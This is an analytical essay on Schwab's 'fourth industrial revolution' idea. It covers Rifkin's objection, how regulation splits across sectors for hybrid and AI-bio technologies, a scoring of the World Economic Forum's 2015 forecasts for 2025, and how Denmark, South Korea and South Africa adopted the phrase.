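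The new part of making an AI-designed protein comes at the start. A model trained on known proteins proposes a shape and then a chain of amino acids that should fold into it. A laboratory obtains DNA that encodes the chain, puts the DNA into cells and tests what the cells make. These last stages closely resemble the insulin work of 1978, but the insulin scientists copied a human protein, while the model can propose one that no organism has ever made. This is a very powerful form of tool-sharing, and the product is an ordinary biological molecule.

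A plain chatbot takes in text and returns text. It needs data centres and electricity, but so did a mainframe in 1965, and the chatbot belongs to the digital sphere under any of the three readings. It is also what most people now think of as AI. If a technology had to fuse the spheres to be revolutionary, the chatbot would hardly qualify. But the same program that drafts a letter can explain a laboratory technique to a beginner, so it can matter a great deal to biology though it has no biological parts.

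### Rifkin's objection

Jeremy Rifkin, the American writer who criticized Schwab in 2016, accepts that the lines between the spheres are blurring but denies that this is new. He had published *The Third Industrial Revolution* in 2011, so he had a reason to defend his own numbering, but his argument deserves full consideration.

In *The 2016 World Economic Forum Misfires with its Fourth Industrial Revolution Theme*, Rifkin argues that digitisation reduces sounds, images, physical processes and living systems to "pure information", which people can store in the same machines, recombine and link in networks. A computer, for example, represents both a song and a gene sequence as strings of symbols. Blurring the lines between the spheres is therefore what digital technology normally does, and it has done so for decades. Since digital technology defines the third industrial revolution, Rifkin concludes,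 this blurring cannot mark the beginning of a fourth.

Rifkin suggests that Schwab may have sensed this weakness, because Schwab's essay moves from what the technologies do to the speed and scale of their effects, the three marks discussed above. Rifkin finds nothing new there either, since computer chips had been growing more powerful and cheaper at an exponential rate for decades. By his account, the first industrial revolution turned a largely agricultural society into an industrial one in less than forty years, and he doubts that Schwab would have announced a second revolution halfway through because change had sped up.

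He offers a different test. A new industrial revolution arrives when new means of communication, new sources of energy and new forms of transport come together:

| Revolution, in Rifkin's scheme | Communication | Energy | Transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Steam-powered printing, telegraph | Coal | Locomotives on national railways |
| Second | Telephone, radio, television | Cheap oil, centralised electricity | Motor vehicles on national roads |
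| Third | The internet | Digitally managed renewable energy | Satellite-guided and eventually driverless vehicles |

By this scheme the third revolution is still under way, and he expects the transition to take thirty to forty years. A fourth would need some future technology as powerful as digitisation.

Schwab concedes much of this in his book, writing that all the technologies on his list, including the physical and biological ones, "leverage the pervasive power of digitization". The usual defence, which Philbeck and Davis offer, is that every revolution rests on the one before. That does expose a flaw in Rifkin's reasoning, which would also make computers part of the electrical revolution.

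A better reply is that digitisation in Rifkin's sense turns things in the world into data, as when a scan produces a picture of a heart, whereas robots, gene editors and machines that synthesise DNA use data to change the world. A wrong instruction to one of them can break a bone or alter an organism. Philbeck and Davis rely on much the same difference when they call the revolution "epi-digital".

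This reply identifies a real difference, but the difference does not begin in 2000. The milling machine turned data into metal parts in 1952, and the insulin scientists turned a known sequence into a drug in 1978. Schwab has to rely on cost and scale to defend that date. His most striking figures are for sequencing a human genome, which took more than ten years and $2.7 billion the first time, and a few hours and less than $1,000 by 2016. But reading a genome turns biology into data, which is what Rifkin says the third revolution does. Rifkin has the stronger argument on whether the fourth revolution differs in kind from the third, and the remaining disagreement is over what to call it.

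### Convergence before and after Schwab

Convergence was a theme of American science policy well before Schwab's essay. In 2002 Mihail Roco and William Sims Bainbridge of the US National Science Foundation edited *Converging Technologies for Improving Human Performance*, a report that promoted combining nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science (NBIC). The first three correspond roughly to Schwab's physical, biological and digital spheres, but cognitive science has no sphere in his scheme.

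*Progress in convergence* (Bainbridge and Roco, 2006) traces the idea to a conference on nanotechnology in 2000. Scientists were learning to measure and arrange matter at the scale of billionths of a metre, where living and non-living things consist of the same atoms and molecules. A tool that works at that scale can work on either. This reason for the spheres to blur does not depend on digitisation, so it partly answers Rifkin. The conference's date also gives Schwab some support, because researchers were discussing convergence when he says the revolution began.

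The link between fields turned out to be mostly computational. In its annual report of September 2026, the World Economic Forum describes AI as a "connective layer" between technologies that used to advance separately. The phrase comes from its account of the Technology Convergence Initiative, its current programme on convergence. According to the Forum's *Enabling leaders to navigate and act at the intersection of frontier technologies*, the initiative tracks 246 components in eight domains and has identified 23 combinations. The domains are AI, computing, engineering biology, robotics, advanced materials, spatial intelligence (which includes augmented reality and 3D simulation), quantum technology and next-generation energy.

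The World Economic Forum wrote *Technology Convergence* (2026), the initiative's second major report, with the consultancy Capgemini. It describes convergence in three parts: technologies combine, the industries that supply and use them reorganise around the combination, and wider adoption cuts costs and makes further combinations possible. These processes happen at the same time and reinforce one another. The report advises companies to pair a mature technology with an immature one. The smartphone, for instance, ran on existing telephone networks and added cameras, apps and new screens, which forced network operators to change how they priced data.

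Some of the Forum's new material weakens the old claim. The Forum writes that combining new technologies with mature ones has driven "every major computing wave", giving the example of 1950s mainframes, which joined stable grid power to the first semiconductors. It says that the pace and breadth of the possibilities have grown, which is a claim about degree. The three spheres also play little part. Of the first four industries the report examines (laboratories, surgery, manufacturing and electricity grids), only laboratories draw on engineering biology.

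The case studies are also the best evidence that the spheres have not merged. The Forum found that when companies combine technologies, new bottlenecks tend to appear where the physical and the digital meet, which could not happen if the boundary between them had dissolved. AI now proposes more biological experiments than people can carry out by hand, so laboratory work limits the pace of research. Factory owners who want an accurate computer model of their plant have to measure the real one, and some use robots from Gecko Robotics to inspect it for corrosion. Surgeons in the United States long used robots in fewer than 20% of procedures, but the robots spread faster once manufacturers designed them to fit existing operating rooms.

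The purpose has also changed since 2016. *Technology Convergence Is Redefining Competitive Advantage* (2026), the World Economic Forum's press release for the report, is about which organisations and countries are pulling ahead. That is useful to a company deciding what to build, but it gives a government no guidance on who should regulate the result.

### Regulators divided by sector

Governments do not need the spheres to collapse to have a problem. Tool-sharing and hybrids are enough, and they cause different kinds of trouble.

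Hybrid products tend to have too many regulators. Since 1990, American law has handled some of them by putting one regulator in the lead. When a product combines a drug with a device, the Food and Drug Administration assigns it to the division responsible for whichever part does the main medical work. In 2017 the agency approved an antipsychotic tablet containing a Proteus sensor, much like Schwab's smart pill. The drug division took the lead, and the agency had already cleared the sensor as a device in 2012.

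Coordination is harder when the regulators belong to different governments. In the United States, federal officials have traditionally regulated the design of vehicles while the states license drivers, but a robotaxi's software is both part of the vehicle and its driver. Işık and Evers add that robotaxis depend on constant connectivity, detailed maps, remote monitoring and software updates, any of which can fail or give an attacker a way in. Cybersecurity specialists and vehicle safety engineers have separate standards and habits, but they need to work from one set of requirements because a successful attack on the software could cause a crash. Nothing about this case suggests that public authorities cannot write those requirements.

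Tool-sharing can also cause a worse problem by leaving a gap between regulators. For example, a developer might restrict a general-purpose AI model's biology abilities to approved users because they could help someone handle a dangerous pathogen. Companies already run such schemes, known as trusted access. In May 2026, OpenAI widened access to GPT-Rosalind, its life-sciences model, to include vetted developers and American government partners working on biological defence, as described in *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*.

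The first authority with a say is the AI regulator. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk must assess and reduce biological risks, but they have a good deal of discretion over how. *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, a paper from the AI policy research centre GovAI, finds that companies use different methods and baselines, so officials struggle to compare the results. Most evaluations have also focused on the public version of a model. They have covered trusted access less consistently, although approved users may get abilities that the public doesn't.

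The company then decides who counts as trusted. After that, the work moves into a laboratory, where safety officials have authority over premises, staff and materials but not over the advice a researcher got from a chatbot. GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* warns that AI will bring more people into advanced biology, including hobbyists and poorly funded laboratories working at the margins of the normal safety rules. Most of them will mean no harm, so the paper calls on governments to prepare for accidents as well as deliberate attacks, which have had most of the attention so far.

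If something goes wrong, a court may have to divide the blame among the developer, the laboratory and the user. In October 2026 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit that also works on biological threats, called for insurers, lawyers and biosecurity experts to work out together who should be responsible. The group's *Rethinking Insurance and Legal Responsibility for AI-Enabled Biology* describes that conversation as overdue.

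The American rule for drugs and devices would not help here, because it assigns a product by its main use, and users decide what a general-purpose model is for. The EU sensibly places a duty on the developer whatever the use, but that covers only the beginning of the chain. Part of Schwab's reasoning holds, since no single agency knows enough about both AI and pathogens, and developers hold information that all the agencies need. Legislators could require developers to disclose that information and put one authority in charge, without giving companies a share in the decision.

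Raj Panjabi, a former White House biosecurity official, thinks that voluntary safeguards are not enough. In *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official* (2026), he calls for clear triggers for action before a crisis. A trigger is only useful if somebody has the power to act on it. The first warning might appear in a company's test results, a laboratory's accident log or a hospital's admissions, and different authorities watch each.

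## How the Forum's forecasts for 2025 turned out

Schwab's claim that technology moves too fast for governments came with forecasts for specific years. In September 2015, three months before his essay appeared, the Forum published a survey of when 21 technologies would become mainstream. Schwab reprinted it in his book to illustrate the shifts he said the new revolution was setting off. Most of the forecasts were for 2025, so they can now be checked.

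### What the survey asked

The World Economic Forum's *Deep Shift* (2015) came from a council of executives and academics chaired by Victoria Espinel, who ran a trade association for software companies. The council listed 21 "tipping points", moments when a technology reaches mainstream society. Thirteen were quantities, such as 90% of people using smartphones, and eight were firsts, such as the first transplant of a 3D-printed liver. In March 2015 the council began surveying executives and experts in information technology, and it received 816 responses. Respondents estimated when each tipping point would occur, choosing from options that ran from "it has already happened" to "20+ years", or answered "never".

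For each item, the council reported the share of respondents who expected it within ten years, which became the share expecting it "by 2025", and an average date that excluded people who answered "never". The exclusion hardly affects the average for driverless cars, because only 1% answered "never". But 30.5% thought an AI would never sit on a company's board, so the average date of 2026 for that item comes only from the others.

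Most respondents expected 20 of the 21 tipping points to occur by 2025, and more than 80% expected 11 of them. Schwab overstated these results when he wrote that the tipping points were "all expected to occur in the next 10 years", as four of the average dates fall in 2026 or 2027.

The Forum has not always acknowledged that it makes forecasts. In December 2014 the World Economic Forum (2014) told a critic that "we do not make predictions". Nine months later, *Robots in the Boardroom and Other Technology Tipping Points* (World Economic Forum, 2015), the press release for the survey, said that the survey "predicts dates when game-changing technologies become mainstream".

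### What had happened by the end of 2025

The table covers twelve of the 21 items.

| Tipping point | Share expecting it by 2025 | Position at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% of people have free, unlimited storage | 91.0% | Missed: about a quarter of people were offline |
| First robotic pharmacist in the US | 86.5% | Arguably met before the survey |
| First implantable mobile phone on sale | 81.7% | Missed |
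| 90% of people use smartphones | 80.7% | Missed: about 59% used mobile internet |
| 90% of people have regular internet access | 78.8% | Missed: 74% were online |
| Driverless cars are 10% of US cars | 78.2% | Missed: about 0.001% |
| First transplant of a 3D-printed liver | 76.4% | Missed |
| AI performs 30% of corporate audits | 75.4% | Missed: auditors used AI, but accountants still ran and signed the audits |
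| A government first collects tax via a blockchain | 73.1% | Arguably met in 2018 |
| First city of over 50,000 with no traffic lights | 63.7% | Met before the survey |
| 10% of world output stored on blockchains | 57.9% | Missed: about 2.5% |
| First AI on a corporate board | 45.2% | Arguably met, perhaps before the survey |

The forecast for driverless cars missed by the widest margin. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, runs by far the largest American fleet. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a filing with the federal road safety regulator, covers 3,067 self-driving Waymo vehicles. Americans own more than 250 million cars and light trucks, so this was about one vehicle in 80,000. According to DiMauro's *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (2026), the fleet had reached 4,000 by October 2026, and the company wants 20,000 by the end of 2027. If the fleet then grew fivefold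 every year, an extraordinary rate for a physical product, it would reach a tenth of American vehicles around the middle of 2032.

Internet access came much closer to the forecast of 90%. The survey report put it at 43% of the world's population in 2015. *Almost three-quarters of the population are online* (2025), from the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, puts it at 74% in 2025, about two-thirds of the way to the forecast. The figure was 94% in high-income countries but only 23% in low-income ones. Respondents who worked in the technology industry may have been generalising from the places they knew. With 74% of people online, free storage can't have reached 90% of people either, though respondents had expected that earliest of all, in 2018.

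No one counts smartphone users exactly as the survey defined them, so the nearest measure is mobile internet use. *The State of Mobile Internet Connectivity 2025* (2025), from the mobile operators' association GSMA, put it at 58% of the world's population at the end of 2024. GSMA's research arm, GSMA Intelligence, put it at 59% a year later.

Blockchain grew enormously but still fell short of the forecast. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep synchronized without a central record-keeper, and its best-known use is bitcoin. The survey report valued the bitcoin on its blockchain at $20 billion, or 0.025% of world output. By the end of 2025 all cryptocurrencies together were worth about $3 trillion, or 2.5% of output, a quarter of the 10% forecast. The comparison is loose because it sets a stock of assets against a year's production.

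Respondents doubted the AI director more than anything else on the list, yet it is one of the forecasts that more plausibly came true. In October 2025 Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, gave a voting board seat to SKAI, a system built on a Kazakh language model. The fund's *First in the Region* (2025) says that SKAI analyses the fund's internal documents and board decisions since 2008. It first joined a meeting on 17 October, according to the fund's *Olzhas Bektenov to Hold a Meeting of the Board of Directors* (2025). The significance of the appointment is doubtful. SKAI has one vote on a board of seven, and people write its prompts, as a media analyst told Fergana, a news agency that covers Central Asia. IT specialists the agency consulted called the appointment a publicity stunt. Samruk-Kazyna's annual report for 2025 describes SKAI as a group of assistants for work such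 as procurement and risk management. A Hong Kong investment firm had already announced a voting algorithm on its board in May 2014, ten months before the survey began.

Several other "firsts" were badly specified in the same way. Thimphu, the capital of Bhutan, had well over 50,000 people and no traffic lights in 2015, because police officers directed traffic. Denmark had replaced its census with government registers in 1981, which satisfies the item about "big-data sources" if registers count as big data. A San Francisco hospital opened a pharmacy in 2011 where robots prepared doses. Ohio let businesses pay state taxes in bitcoin from November 2018, but a payment company converted the coins into dollars first, and the state ended the scheme within a year.

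Six of the eight predicted firsts can be defended on a generous reading, which counts the 3D-printed car because small manufacturers have sold cars with printed body parts. All thirteen forecasts of quantities appear to have failed, most by a wide margin. The forecast of a trillion connected sensors is hard to check, but analysts counted only about 20 billion connected devices in 2025 besides phones and computers, and each would have needed to carry dozens of sensors. 91.2% of respondents expected a tenth of people to be wearing connected clothing, but it is still rare unless smartwatches count.

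Schwab's book adds two items that the survey did not cover, so it gives no share of respondents or date for them. The first, the birth of a gene-edited human, happened in 2018, less than three years after the book appeared. The second, a person with a fully artificial memory implanted in the brain, has not happened, although American researchers have used electrodes to improve patients' recall.

### Scoring the forecasts

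A common way to score a forecast is to treat it as a probability and square the difference between that probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. Scores range from 0 for a perfect forecast to 1 for a completely confident wrong one, and forecasting 50% every time scores 0.25.

Applied to three of the items, the method gives:

| Item | Forecast | Outcome | Squared error |
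|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless cars | 0.782 | 0 | 0.782² = 0.612 |
| World output on blockchains | 0.579 | 0 | 0.579² = 0.335 |
| AI on a board | 0.452 | 1 | (1 − 0.452)² = 0.300 |

The average is 0.416, much worse than guessing. If SKAI does not count as a director, the third error falls to 0.204 and the average to 0.384, still worse than guessing.

Scoring these forecasts by squared error is somewhat unfair to the respondents, because it treats the share of people who expected an event as a probability, and the survey didn't ask them how confident they were. Suppose every respondent had thought there was a 60% chance of a printed liver transplant by 2025, and had answered with the period in which it became more likely than not. The survey would then have reported 100%, although each respondent saw a 40% chance that it wouldn't happen. A reported 78% could come from people who were only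 slightly inclined to say yes, or from a group split between those who were certain and those who dismissed the idea.

Counting majorities avoids the problem, but the result is still poor. A majority expected each of the thirteen quantities to be reached by 2025, and apparently none was. The 816 respondents also worked in one industry and presumably read much the same news, so their answers were not independent.

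### The Future of Jobs reports

The Forum's other well-known forecasts are about employment. Its *Future of Jobs* reports, published since 2016, are based on surveys of how large employers expect their workforces to change. Most editions extrapolate from the answers to the wider economy.

| Edition | Forecast period | Jobs lost | Jobs created | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2015–2020 | 7.1 million | 2 million | −5.1 million |
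| 2018 | To 2022 | 75 million | 133 million | +58 million |
| 2020 | To 2025 | 85 million | 97 million | +12 million |
| 2023 | To 2027 | 83 million | 69 million | −14 million |
| 2025 | To 2030 | 92 million | 170 million | +78 million |

The editions cover different countries and use different methods, so their totals are not strictly comparable. Still, the forecast net change in jobs has switched between gain and loss three times in nine years, which suggests that it depends a good deal on employers' mood and how the results are scaled up.

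Nobody can check most of these totals, because statistical offices count how many people have jobs but not how many lost them to technology. The pandemic also overwhelmed the changes predicted in the first two forecasts. The International Labour Organization, the United Nations agency for work, estimated that the working hours lost in 2020 equalled 255 million full-time jobs, fifty times the net loss predicted in the 2016 edition. Before the pandemic, there was little sign of the predicted loss in the United States, one of the countries covered, where unemployment was 3.5% at the end of 2019, close to its lowest in fifty years.

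The forecasts of automation are easier to check, because the Forum asked employers the same question in later editions. In 2018 employers estimated that machines did 29% of the work, measured in hours spent on tasks, and they expected 42% by 2022 and 52% by 2025. The 2020 edition put the figure at 33% and lowered the forecast for 2025 to 47%. The 2023 edition put the figure at 34%. Employers had expected a rise of 13 percentage points between 2018 and 2022 but reported a rise of five. The Forum noted in 2023 that automation had advanced less than its earlier respondents expected.

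The 2025 edition changed the question by adding a category for work that people and machines do together. Employers put 22% of tasks mainly with technology, 30% in the shared category and 47% mainly with people. Counting half of the shared work as done by machines brings their share to 37%, still well short of both earlier forecasts for 2025. These figures are employers' impressions, collected before AI agents became common in software work, so they are a poor guide to the pace of automation since then, but they are clear enough to test what large companies expected in 2018 and 2020.

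### Why the forecasts missed

The survey respondents knew their technologies well, and in most cases they were right about the direction. More people are online, more cars drive themselves and cryptocurrencies are worth far more. But the respondents misjudged how quickly people and organisations would adopt the technologies. Sammartino objected in *Why predicting the future is more about sociology than technology* that the forecasts concentrated on what technology could do and neglected social and economic incentives. Those incentives explain several of the misses. An implanted phone requires surgery and offers little that a phone in a pocket does not. Factories can usually mould a plastic cup more cheaply than a 3D printer can build one, and shareholders want an auditor they can sue.

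Forecasting ten years ahead may also have encouraged optimism. In ITPro's *2020 vision*, a look back at technology predictions, the futurist Brian David Johnson says he always forecasts a decade ahead because it is just over the horizon but near enough to glimpse. A decade is also long enough for respondents to assume that someone will have solved the remaining problems.

The survey's biggest failure was leaving out general-purpose AI programs that anyone can ask to write a letter, explain a diagnosis or produce working code. Its only two items directly about AI were the seat on the board and the share of audits. The World Economic Forum's *Top 10 emerging technologies of 2015* (2015), which a different panel of 18 experts compiled, already included "emergent artificial intelligence" in the month the survey began. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and by October 2025 the company reported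 800 million weekly users, roughly a tenth of the world's population, which is the proportion the council had chosen as the tipping point for internet-connected clothes.

### What the record says about speed

These results weaken one part of Schwab's case, because officials had longer to act on most of the 21 items than his readers would have supposed. Governments had to deal with only a few thousand driverless cars, mostly in a handful of cities, and had time to watch them. If adoption had matched the survey, they would have had ten years to prepare for some 25 million.

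The survey measured only the speed of technology, not the speed of law, so its results don't show that governments kept up. A small fleet can also change quickly. According to its recall filing, Waymo released new driving software in August 2025 and deployed it broadly in mid-September. On 22 September one of its cars passed a school bus that still had its stop arm out, the first known case of a fault in the new software. The company found the cause in October, updated every affected car by 17 November, and filed the recall on 10 December, after completing the repair. Authorities applied ordinary traffic law within days of the first known case, and Waymo knew of 12 citations, the first dated 25 September. But only the company could have found the faulty instruction in its code.

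Regulators can also move fast when they already have the power to act. In October 2023 a driverless car operated by Cruise, then Waymo's main American rival, dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits about three weeks later, and its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi business the following year. Driverless cars fell short of the forecast partly because public authorities could refuse to allow them.

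ChatGPT is the best evidence for Schwab's view, since it reached hundreds of millions of people within three years and the council had not listed anything like it. An official who had used the survey in 2015 to decide which rules to write first would have started with smart clothing and free storage. The experts' failure to foresee what happened supports rules that officials can revise quickly, whatever the average pace of change. It gives much less support to the idea that governments should rely on industry for foresight. Companies know a great deal about their own products, as the Waymo recall shows, but the survey's 816 respondents from the technology sector predicted poorly what the public would be using in ten years.

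## How governments and critics have used the phrase

The phrase "fourth industrial revolution" is a frame, a way of describing events that favours some responses over others, whether or not such a revolution is under way. Taxi apps show how much a frame can matter. Nobody disputed what Uber's app did, but Uber argued that it was a digital platform that introduced drivers to passengers, which would have put it under the light rules for online services. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice decided instead that Uber was a taxi company that took bookings by phone, and so needed the same permits as other taxi companies.

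Schwab's phrase can affect which questions officials ask. Officials who believe that a revolution has begun will ask how their country can keep up, but if they thought the computer industry was simply growing, they might also ask how much of that growth they wanted.

### Schwab's common narrative

Schwab openly wants to influence how people talk about technology. In his book he says that poor leadership and weak institutions could hold the revolution back, as could the lack of "a consistent, positive and common narrative". He thinks such a narrative is essential to "avoid a popular backlash". The World Economic Forum's *How can we embrace the opportunities of the Fourth Industrial Revolution* (2016), an article from the month of the Davos meeting, also calls for a "positive shared narrative" to accompany new forms of governance.

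Requiring a narrative about a large change to be positive decides in advance part of what the public should debate, though there is nothing sinister in wanting people to share an understanding of the change. Schwab also treats a backlash as a hazard to avoid, when it might be evidence that the changes are hurting people. He knows this is possible, since he describes workers who expect no rise in their real income over their lifetimes.

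Schwab writes that new technologies are about to bring momentous change throughout the world, "inevitably so". But he also says that technology is "not an exogenous force over which we have no control", and that people are not limited to either accepting or rejecting it.

He can hold both views if he means that change is inevitable but its form is still open. On that reading, though, the public can choose only how to adapt, and societies have often had more choice than that. Many countries prohibit editing genes that children would inherit. Germany closed its last nuclear power stations in 2023, although enthusiasts had hailed atomic energy as a fourth industrial revolution in 1948.

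### The charge of ideology

Schwab's revolution fails Ian Moll's historical test, and Moll makes the fullest case against the phrase in *The Fourth Industrial Revolution: A New Ideology*. He uses "ideology" to mean a mostly unspoken system of beliefs that makes a social order seem natural and hides who benefits from it. His argument has four premises: no such revolution is happening, people believe in it because of how its promoters talk, the belief has become common sense, and it serves the rich and powerful.

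The evidence on AI's costs and capabilities since 2022 weakens the first premise. Moll could partly concede this without losing the argument, because an ideology can contain a good deal of truth.

For the second premise, Moll reduces talk about the revolution to a formula:

1. List between seven and fifteen technologies, mostly digital, and present them as new even if they are not.
2. Declare that they are converging as never before.
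3. Predict that they will transform every part of life.
4. Cite the earlier industrial revolutions as precedents.
5. Name one or two core technologies for each of those, such as the steam engine for the first.

The formula is satirical, but it fits real documents. In December 2018 South Africa's government published a concept paper for its new commission in the Department of Telecommunications and Postal Services' *Invitation to Nominate Candidates for the Presidential Commission on Fourth Industrial Revolution* (2018). Officials listed ten technologies, from the internet of things to 3D printing, and described their convergence with the physical and biological worlds. They forecast a fundamental change in how people live and work, and added a chart that ran from steam power to smart factories. The paper therefore includes all five steps of the formula. However, a formula can spread because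 it is persuasive or because it is convenient, and someone describing a real revolution might follow the same steps.

Moll explains how such talk becomes common sense by drawing on the Italian Marxist Antonio Gramsci, who held that a dominant group rules mainly through the consent of everyone else. Moll observes that both conservatives and progressives now treat the revolution as a fact. He also quotes Alison Gillwald, a digital policy researcher, who called Schwab's idea "one of the most successful lobbying and policy influence instruments of our time".

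Moll's argument depends mainly on his claim about whose interests the phrase serves. He argues that the free-market order was losing public trust after the 2008 financial crisis, and that promising a new revolution promoted that order better than calling for its repair. People who accept the story, he says, attribute social change to technology rather than political decisions. The campaigner Naomi Klein, whom he quotes, adds that Davos themes suggest the winners will solve the world's problems voluntarily, so governments feel less pressure to act.

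Schwab's treatment of inequality gives Moll some support. Schwab doesn't conceal the inequality, since he says plainly that the gains go mostly to innovators, investors and shareholders. But he also reports that innovation, by making equipment cheaper, accounts for half of the fall in labour's share of national income. He then uses the revolution to explain the widening gap in wealth and doesn't explain the other half of the fall. Weaker unions, trade and tax policy are obvious possible causes, and governments have some influence over all of them.

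Klein's causal claim is less convincing. If the phrase mainly discouraged governments from acting, its most eager adopters should have regulated least, but South Korea adopted it as eagerly as any country and has since passed a binding AI law. Company executives can also benefit from an idea that is true, or that others came to believe without their influence. Moll doesn't compare countries that adopted the phrase with similar countries that did not, which he would need to do to show that it changed policy.

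### Inevitability, and the case of Denmark

A narrower criticism concerns the word "inevitably". Chris Barton, then a doctoral student at Arizona State University, argued in *The Fourth Industrial Revolution Will Not Bring the Future We Want* (Technology and Society, 2021) that calling technologies inevitable closes off criticism of them. If the future is fixed, people can only prepare for it, and someone who asks whether it is a good one seems to have missed the point.

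Barton uses the example of ride-sharing, which Schwab praises for letting people travel without owning a car. Buses and walking also do this. But buses don't appear on lists of revolutionary technologies, so cities may feel obliged to make room for Uber and not for buses. In Barton's view, using the phrase sorts technologies into the exciting and the irrelevant while seeming only to describe them.

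Barton also accuses promoters of circular reasoning, saying that they call certain technologies revolutionary because a revolution is under way, and then cite the spread of those technologies as proof of the revolution. The criticism is fair to many speeches but not quite to Schwab, who offers separate evidence, of mixed quality, about speed and scale.

In a 2020 study, Kasper Schiølin, a Danish scholar of science and technology, examined how the idea of a Fourth Industrial Revolution spread from the Forum into one country's politics. He built on the concept of a sociotechnical imaginary, which Sheila Jasanoff of Harvard developed with Sang-Hyun Kim. The term means a society's shared vision of a desirable future, reached through science and technology, that it builds into its institutions.

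Schiølin's own term for the Forum's version is "future essentialism". Its promoters treat the future as something with a fixed nature that experts can know in advance. It will be good for those who grasp it in time and dangerous for those who do not. He read the Forum's publications alongside Danish material and identified three rhetorical strategies:

| Strategy | How it works | Example in Schwab's book |
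|---|---|---|
| Dialectics of pessimism and optimism | Pairs great hope with great danger, so that doing nothing seems reckless | There has never been a time of "greater promise or potential peril" |
| Epochalism | Presents the present as a unique turning point | The revolution is "unlike anything humankind has experienced before" |
| Inevitability | Presents the change as certain | Momentous change will come "inevitably so" |

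Denmark's prime minister, Lars Løkke Rasmussen, took up the idea in 2017 by setting up a Disruption Council to prepare the country's workforce for new technology. He chaired the council, and ministers, employers, trade unions and outside experts sat on it. It finished with a report on the future of work in early 2019.

*The need for speed*, a study of Denmark's official papers on digital policy from 2015 to 2020, finds that their language changed in the middle of 2018. Before then, officials mostly described digital change as inevitable and something to which Danes had to adapt. Afterwards they gave more space to non-economic values and began to write about influencing the technology's development. Rasmussen was still in office, so a new government can't explain the change. The Cambridge Analytica scandal, over a political consultancy's use of Facebook data, and new EU rules on personal data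 had both come that spring, and they may have mattered more than any doubts about Schwab's ideas.

Denmark is good evidence that the frame reached official papers, but it gives less support to the claim that the frame closed off debate there for long. Critics such as Barton are right that talk of inevitability makes refusal sound foolish, but officials can drop such talk within a few years when voters start to worry about something else.

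### The defence, and South Korea's committee

Defenders of the phrase reply that it is useful because technology policy is scattered across ministries, companies and universities, and a shared name gets busy people to focus on it, fund it and train workers for it. Schwab similarly said he wanted his book to raise awareness, give people a framework for thinking and encourage public-private cooperation.

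Korea Information Society's *"Fourth Industrial Revolution" fever in Korea* (2017) describes South Korea as having "latched onto the concept". In October 2017 President Moon Jae-in launched a Presidential Committee on the Fourth Industrial Revolution, promising a "people-centered" revolution. The committee was to deliberate on national strategy and coordinate the ministries.

Most of the members came from outside government. The third of the committee's four terms began with 20 private members and six from the government, according to Bu's *4th Industrial Revolution Committee 3rd Term Launches*. In 2021 the government raised the committee's status and made the prime minister co-chair. Asia Business Daily's *Launch of the 4th Industrial Revolution Committee 4th Term* lists 34 members for the fourth term, including two co-chairs, 19 private members and 13 from the government. Counting the prime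 minister, the government's share of the seats rose from 23% to 41% as the committee gained importance.

The committee mostly gave advice and brokered compromises. It set up a smart cities group of 23 private experts and six officials, and ran meetings it called hackathons, where companies, officials and civic groups negotiated over rules such as those for using personal data. It had less success with Tada, a van-hailing service that taxi drivers fought and parliament effectively banned in 2020. After that dispute, the committee strengthened its role in recommending policy, and in its last year it began overseeing national data policy. It also held a forum on four years of achievements, which included the government's digital stimulus programme, but ministries ran that programme and would probably have done so without the committee.

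Moon's successor, Yoon Suk-yeol, abolished the 4th Industrial Revolution Committee. On 15 July 2022, his science minister presented the plan to abolish it, Kim reported in *Moon Administration's 4th Industrial Revolution Committee Abolished After 5 Years*. Critics had complained that there were too many committees, and officials were reviewing how often each one met and whether the country still needed it.

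Shin Yun-sik, a former telecoms executive, objected a few weeks later, although he thought the committee had mostly failed. In *Expand — not dismantle — the committee*, Shin complained that Moon had declined to chair it, which left it "nothing more than an advisory arm" of the science ministry. He wanted the president to chair the committee and wanted it to have powers as strong as an administrative agency's. As an example, he cited the education ministry's plan to train 150,000 semiconductor workers, which he thought other ministries and private companies should have helped to draw up. His evidence that the committee failed is thin, because he relies on international rankings that depend on far more than one committee. But he argues convincingly that a committee can't coordinate ministries without authority over them.

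Yoon soon set up technology committees of his own. One on digital government began work that September with 19 private members. In September 2024 he opened a Presidential Committee on AI, which South Korea's presidential office presented as the central body for national AI policy. This time the president was the chair, as Shin had wanted, and there were 30 private members. The committee's job was much the same as that of the earlier Fourth Industrial Revolution committee, but its title no longer included the phrase.

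### South Africa's commission

South Africa came to the idea of a Fourth Industrial Revolution partly through Denmark. Members of its parliament took a study tour to Copenhagen in October 2017 and held a round table on the subject in May 2018, according to the Parliament of South Africa's *The Impact of 4IR Technologies* (2025). President Cyril Ramaphosa had meanwhile announced a "Digital Industrial Revolution Commission", which officials renamed to match Schwab's phrase.

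The South African concept paper of December 2018 repeats parts of Schwab's *Foreign Affairs* essay almost word for word, including its case for agile governance. It adds the condition that government must build the capacity "to drive the process robustly". The commission's terms of reference call for the whole of society to take part, with government in the lead. The president was to chair the commission or name someone to do so, appoint and replace its members, and decide how long it lasted.

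Ramaphosa appointed 30 commissioners in April 2019, with Tshilidzi Marwala, an AI researcher who headed the University of Johannesburg, as deputy chair. Moll quotes Marwala as warning that those who failed to master the revolution would end up in "the dustbin of backwardness". The Presidency's *Presidential Commission on the Fourth Industrial Revolution* (2022) lists twelve members from the private sector (including people from Vodacom, Cisco, Accenture and Standard Bank), seven from public bodies, four academics, one representative of a trade union federation and one member of the Forum's network for young people.

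The Presidential Commission on the Fourth Industrial Revolution delivered its report in August 2020, and the cabinet approved it the next month. It recommended investment in skills, a national AI institute, a platform for advanced manufacturing, better use of public data, incentives for new industries and new infrastructure. The commissioners also argued for a more active state, writing in the *Summary Report and Recommendations* (2020) that "the State is central to planning and coordination". They urged the state to use its buying power to create markets for new industries, and criticised existing industrial policy for backing sectors that had little to do with what the government buys.

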